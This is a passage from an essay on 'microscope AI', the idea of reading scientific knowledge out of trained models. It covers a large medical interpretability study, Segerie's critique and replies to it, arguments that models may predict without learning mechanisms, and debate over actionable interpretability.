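The Glyph study of November 2026 is a much larger test of whether knowledge read from a model holds up elsewhere. Its name doesn't refer to microscope AI, and Holland and colleagues explain their aim without using the term. They build on earlier work on sparse autoencoders, including two studies by Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the method largely to make language models safer. Their tools therefore came from the auditing side of Olah's program.

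Holland and colleagues had 4,285 features from their models of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests. They asked whether each one predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years after the scan. That makes

4,285 × 141 = 604,185

possible links. At the usual standard of evidence, which lets through one false link in twenty, about 30,000 would pass by chance alone. The researchers therefore divided the usual 0.05 by the number of links and accepted only those with a *p*-value below about 0.00000008. The 4,463 links that passed are very unlikely to be flukes. They do come from a favorable set of questions, because the researchers had picked the 141 diagnoses that the models' representations predicted best.

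Then they froze everything and repeated the test on 26,976 other patients, using a looser standard because they were now checking particular links. In a held-out group from the first site, 69% of the links passed, compared with 74% at the second site, which had more patients. At a third site in another state, where most patients had no usable laboratory results, they checked only the links from scans and reports, and 55% of those passed.

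In one of the failures, a feature for cancer that had spread was linked to 32 later diagnoses. About 78% of these links held up in the held-out group and 81% at the second site, but none did at the third. Cancer doesn't behave differently from one state to another, and the researchers suspect that hospitals at the third site record diagnoses differently. A model trained on hospital records learns about the hospitals as well as the patients, and only a test at another hospital can show which a finding reflects.

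The researchers also tested whether something else explained each link. A scan that shows fluid in the abdomen may seem to predict liver cancer, when a scarred liver both causes the fluid and raises the risk of cancer. For each link, they adjusted for age, sex, race, weight, smoking and drinking, and for the ten most closely related features from the other kinds of data. The feature for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 links. The feature for a scarred liver kept six of its nine links to liver disease. This kind of adjustment is an advantage of breaking a model into features, since nobody can adjust for "scarred liver" while it is mixed up with everything else in a list of numbers.

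To check whether any of this was new to medicine, they had an AI agent search 342,647 papers for known warning signs of 21 conditions. They could test 411 of these signs on their own patients. A formula based on those signs alone scored 0.749 on average, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. Adding ten of Glyph's features for each condition raised the average to 0.774, so the models contained some information beyond the published warning signs, but not much. The gain was largest for infections and for blood and metabolic disorders, and there was no clear gain for dementia and Alzheimer's.

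The most promising feature is a pattern around the liver and bile ducts that nobody can yet name. It kept 52 of its 96 links after adjustment, and neither earlier gallbladder removal nor known liver disease explains it. It also shows how far Glyph is from the original proposal. A doctor can apply Goodfire's formula to a list of fragment lengths without a network, but to check a new patient for the unnamed pattern, the doctor must run the scan through the image model and the autoencoder and trust the output. Until someone works out what the pattern is, people know only that the model has detected something, and they have to keep using the model to benefit from it. Holland and colleagues do not object to this, and they offer software that explains individual patients' risks and lets AI agents query the features.

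### Segerie's case against it

Segerie wrote the most direct criticism of microscope AI in 2023, as part of a long attack on nearly every argument in Nanda's list. Under his definition, people may run the model, "but only halfway through". He repeats Gwern's point that the incentives all favor agents, and adds two arguments of his own.

One of Segerie's objections was that interpretability had been nearly useless for discovering facts about the world. A study of AlphaZero had looked inside the program only for chess ideas that people and ordinary chess software already had, so it found no new ones. Like Filan, Segerie noted that Go players learn from how programs play, not by studying their internals. He didn't expect anyone to learn category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by reverse-engineering the mathematician Terence Tao's brain, especially when learning from textbooks is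 already hard.

In his other argument, Segerie divides everything a microscope might reveal into what someone has already written down, what nobody can know without experiments or active reasoning, and what is hidden in existing data. For the first kind, people only need a search engine. For the second, the model has to be an agent, so it isn't a microscope. For the third, the model has to find a deep truth just by absorbing data, without exploring anything. Even great mathematicians can't do this, so Segerie suspects that a model that could do this would be too capable to be safe. He calls this reasoning "fuzzy" and says he is quite uncertain.

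The first argument was a fair summary of the evidence in 2023, but later results count against it. The later chess project extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, and Goodfire and Holland's team have extracted medical hypotheses that held up in at least a first test on new patients.

These cases also weaken the second argument, because they belong to the third group and didn't require anything like genius. Nobody had written down that fragment length might indicate Alzheimer's, and Pleiades didn't run any experiments and couldn't have proved a theorem. But it could take in 1.9 trillion pieces of DNA data, far more than a person can read. Segerie may be right about how capable a model must be to find a fact that is hidden because it is deep, but a fairly simple model is enough when the fact is hidden because it is spread thinly over a great many records.

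His case is stronger for the second group. A model can't learn from reading what happens in an experiment that nobody has done. But people can do the experiment and train the next model on the results, which is slower than leaving it to an agent but keeps the agency with people.

The best-known replies to Segerie defend interpretability in general and don't mention microscope AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to judging basic science by its foreseeable uses, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said he thought of interpretability as a way to create new abilities that other safety methods could build on, and didn't try to reason backwards from a particular use. Both replies would justify interpretability research even if microscope AI were hopeless.

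Another commenter gave Segerie some support by estimating that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Someone looking for one idea about blood would not need all of it, but anyone who wanted the whole explanation would have to read full-time for more than three years or rely on another AI system for a summary.

### The model and the world

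In *From Observation to Insight* (July 2026), Ingmar Posner, Anson Lei and Bernhard Schölkopf raise a different objection, that the problem is in the models rather than the tools for reading them. They argue that a model can predict very well without having learned how the world produces the data, in which case no tool will find that knowledge inside it.

The evidence is mixed, as the researchers presenting it acknowledge. In protein models, sparse autoencoders have found features that correspond to real biological structures, such as the sites where other molecules attach. Models of single cells have done worse. Their internals seem to reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes switch others on, and they predict the effect of altering a gene no better than much simpler methods do. The clearest negative example is a study in which researchers trained models on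 the orbits of planets. These predicted the paths accurately, but the researchers found that the models had not learned Newton's mechanics.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose a planet moves around its sun in a circle at constant speed, and a model sees its position *x* at regular intervals, measured from the sun. If the planet turns through an angle *θ* each time, its next position is always

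*x*ₙₑₓₜ = 2 cos *θ* · *x*ₙₒw − *x*ₗₐₛₜ

When *θ* is 60°, 2 cos *θ* is 1, and the rule correctly predicts that a planet that has moved from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). A model that has learned this rule, and can work out *θ* from the last few positions, never makes a mistake. But it contains nothing about mass, force, or the fact that gravity weakens with distance. Someone who extracted the rule from the model would learn something true about circular orbits, but couldn't use it to work out what happens if the sun loses half its mass.

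This can be true even if Olah is right that anyone who understands a model must also understand its data, because Olah's claim is about the data and this one is about the world. Someone who reads the orbit rule understands the data and exactly why the predictions are right, but the model didn't need to learn about gravity to predict the data. Hubinger's version of the idea is also about regularities in the data, so the objection doesn't refute it, but does show that it may offer little.

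Whether a regularity is enough depends on what people want to do with it. A blood test for Alzheimer's only needs one that holds in new patients, whether short fragments cause the disease, result from it, or share a cause with it. A drug has to change something that affects the disease. Holland and colleagues could test their links in thousands of patients, but they say they can't establish causes this way. Establishing causes requires an intervention, and microscope AI can at most suggest where to intervene.

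Posner and his coauthors conclude, more radically, that people should stop hoping to extract explanations after training and should instead train models built from reusable mechanisms. They define a mechanism as a set of things together with a rule for how those things change. They offer the approach as a blueprint. If it worked, it would make microscope AI more useful, because people would have better models to read.

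The planet study counts both for and against interpretability. Nothing in the models' predictions showed that anything was missing, but researchers looked inside the models and found that they hadn't learned mechanics. A microscope that can show people when a model has only learned a shortcut keeps them from mistaking the shortcut for a law.

### What competes for attention

Scientific discovery is now one of many uses of interpretability, and not among the most prominent. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that people should judge the field by what its findings allow them to do, and complain that too few papers pass this test. For 21.8% of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on the subject, at least one reviewer objected that nobody could act on the work.

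Orgad and colleagues name five areas where interpretability has the most to offer: fixing faults that persist as models grow, such as made-up facts; checking that models have the goals people intended; repairing a model without retraining it; designing better models; and explaining a model's behavior in terms that a doctor or a developer can use. All five are about making AI systems better or safer to use. The paper discusses learning from superhuman models later, in one short paragraph that uses AlphaZero's chess as its example. Anthropic's decision in December 2026 to favor safety work that can produce results within 18 months reflects a similar focus on practical benefits.

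Yet knowledge discovery does well by the standard that Orgad and colleagues propose. They want researchers to say exactly what someone should do with a finding and then show that it works, and they count the chess project among the few that did both. They also want comparisons with simpler methods. Segerie had demanded these too, arguing that whatever people do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Glyph meets this demand by comparing its features with published warning signs and diagnosis codes. Goodfire compared fragment length with methylation, but not with what a good biologist might have picked from the cancer literature.

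The original aim of microscope AI has had much less influence, because it conflicts with using interpretability to make deployment safer. Discussing regulation, Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability should make it cheaper to monitor models and limit the harm they do than to rely on "blunt instruments like pausing deployment". Hubinger proposed never deploying the model, and using interpretability to extract what it had learned.
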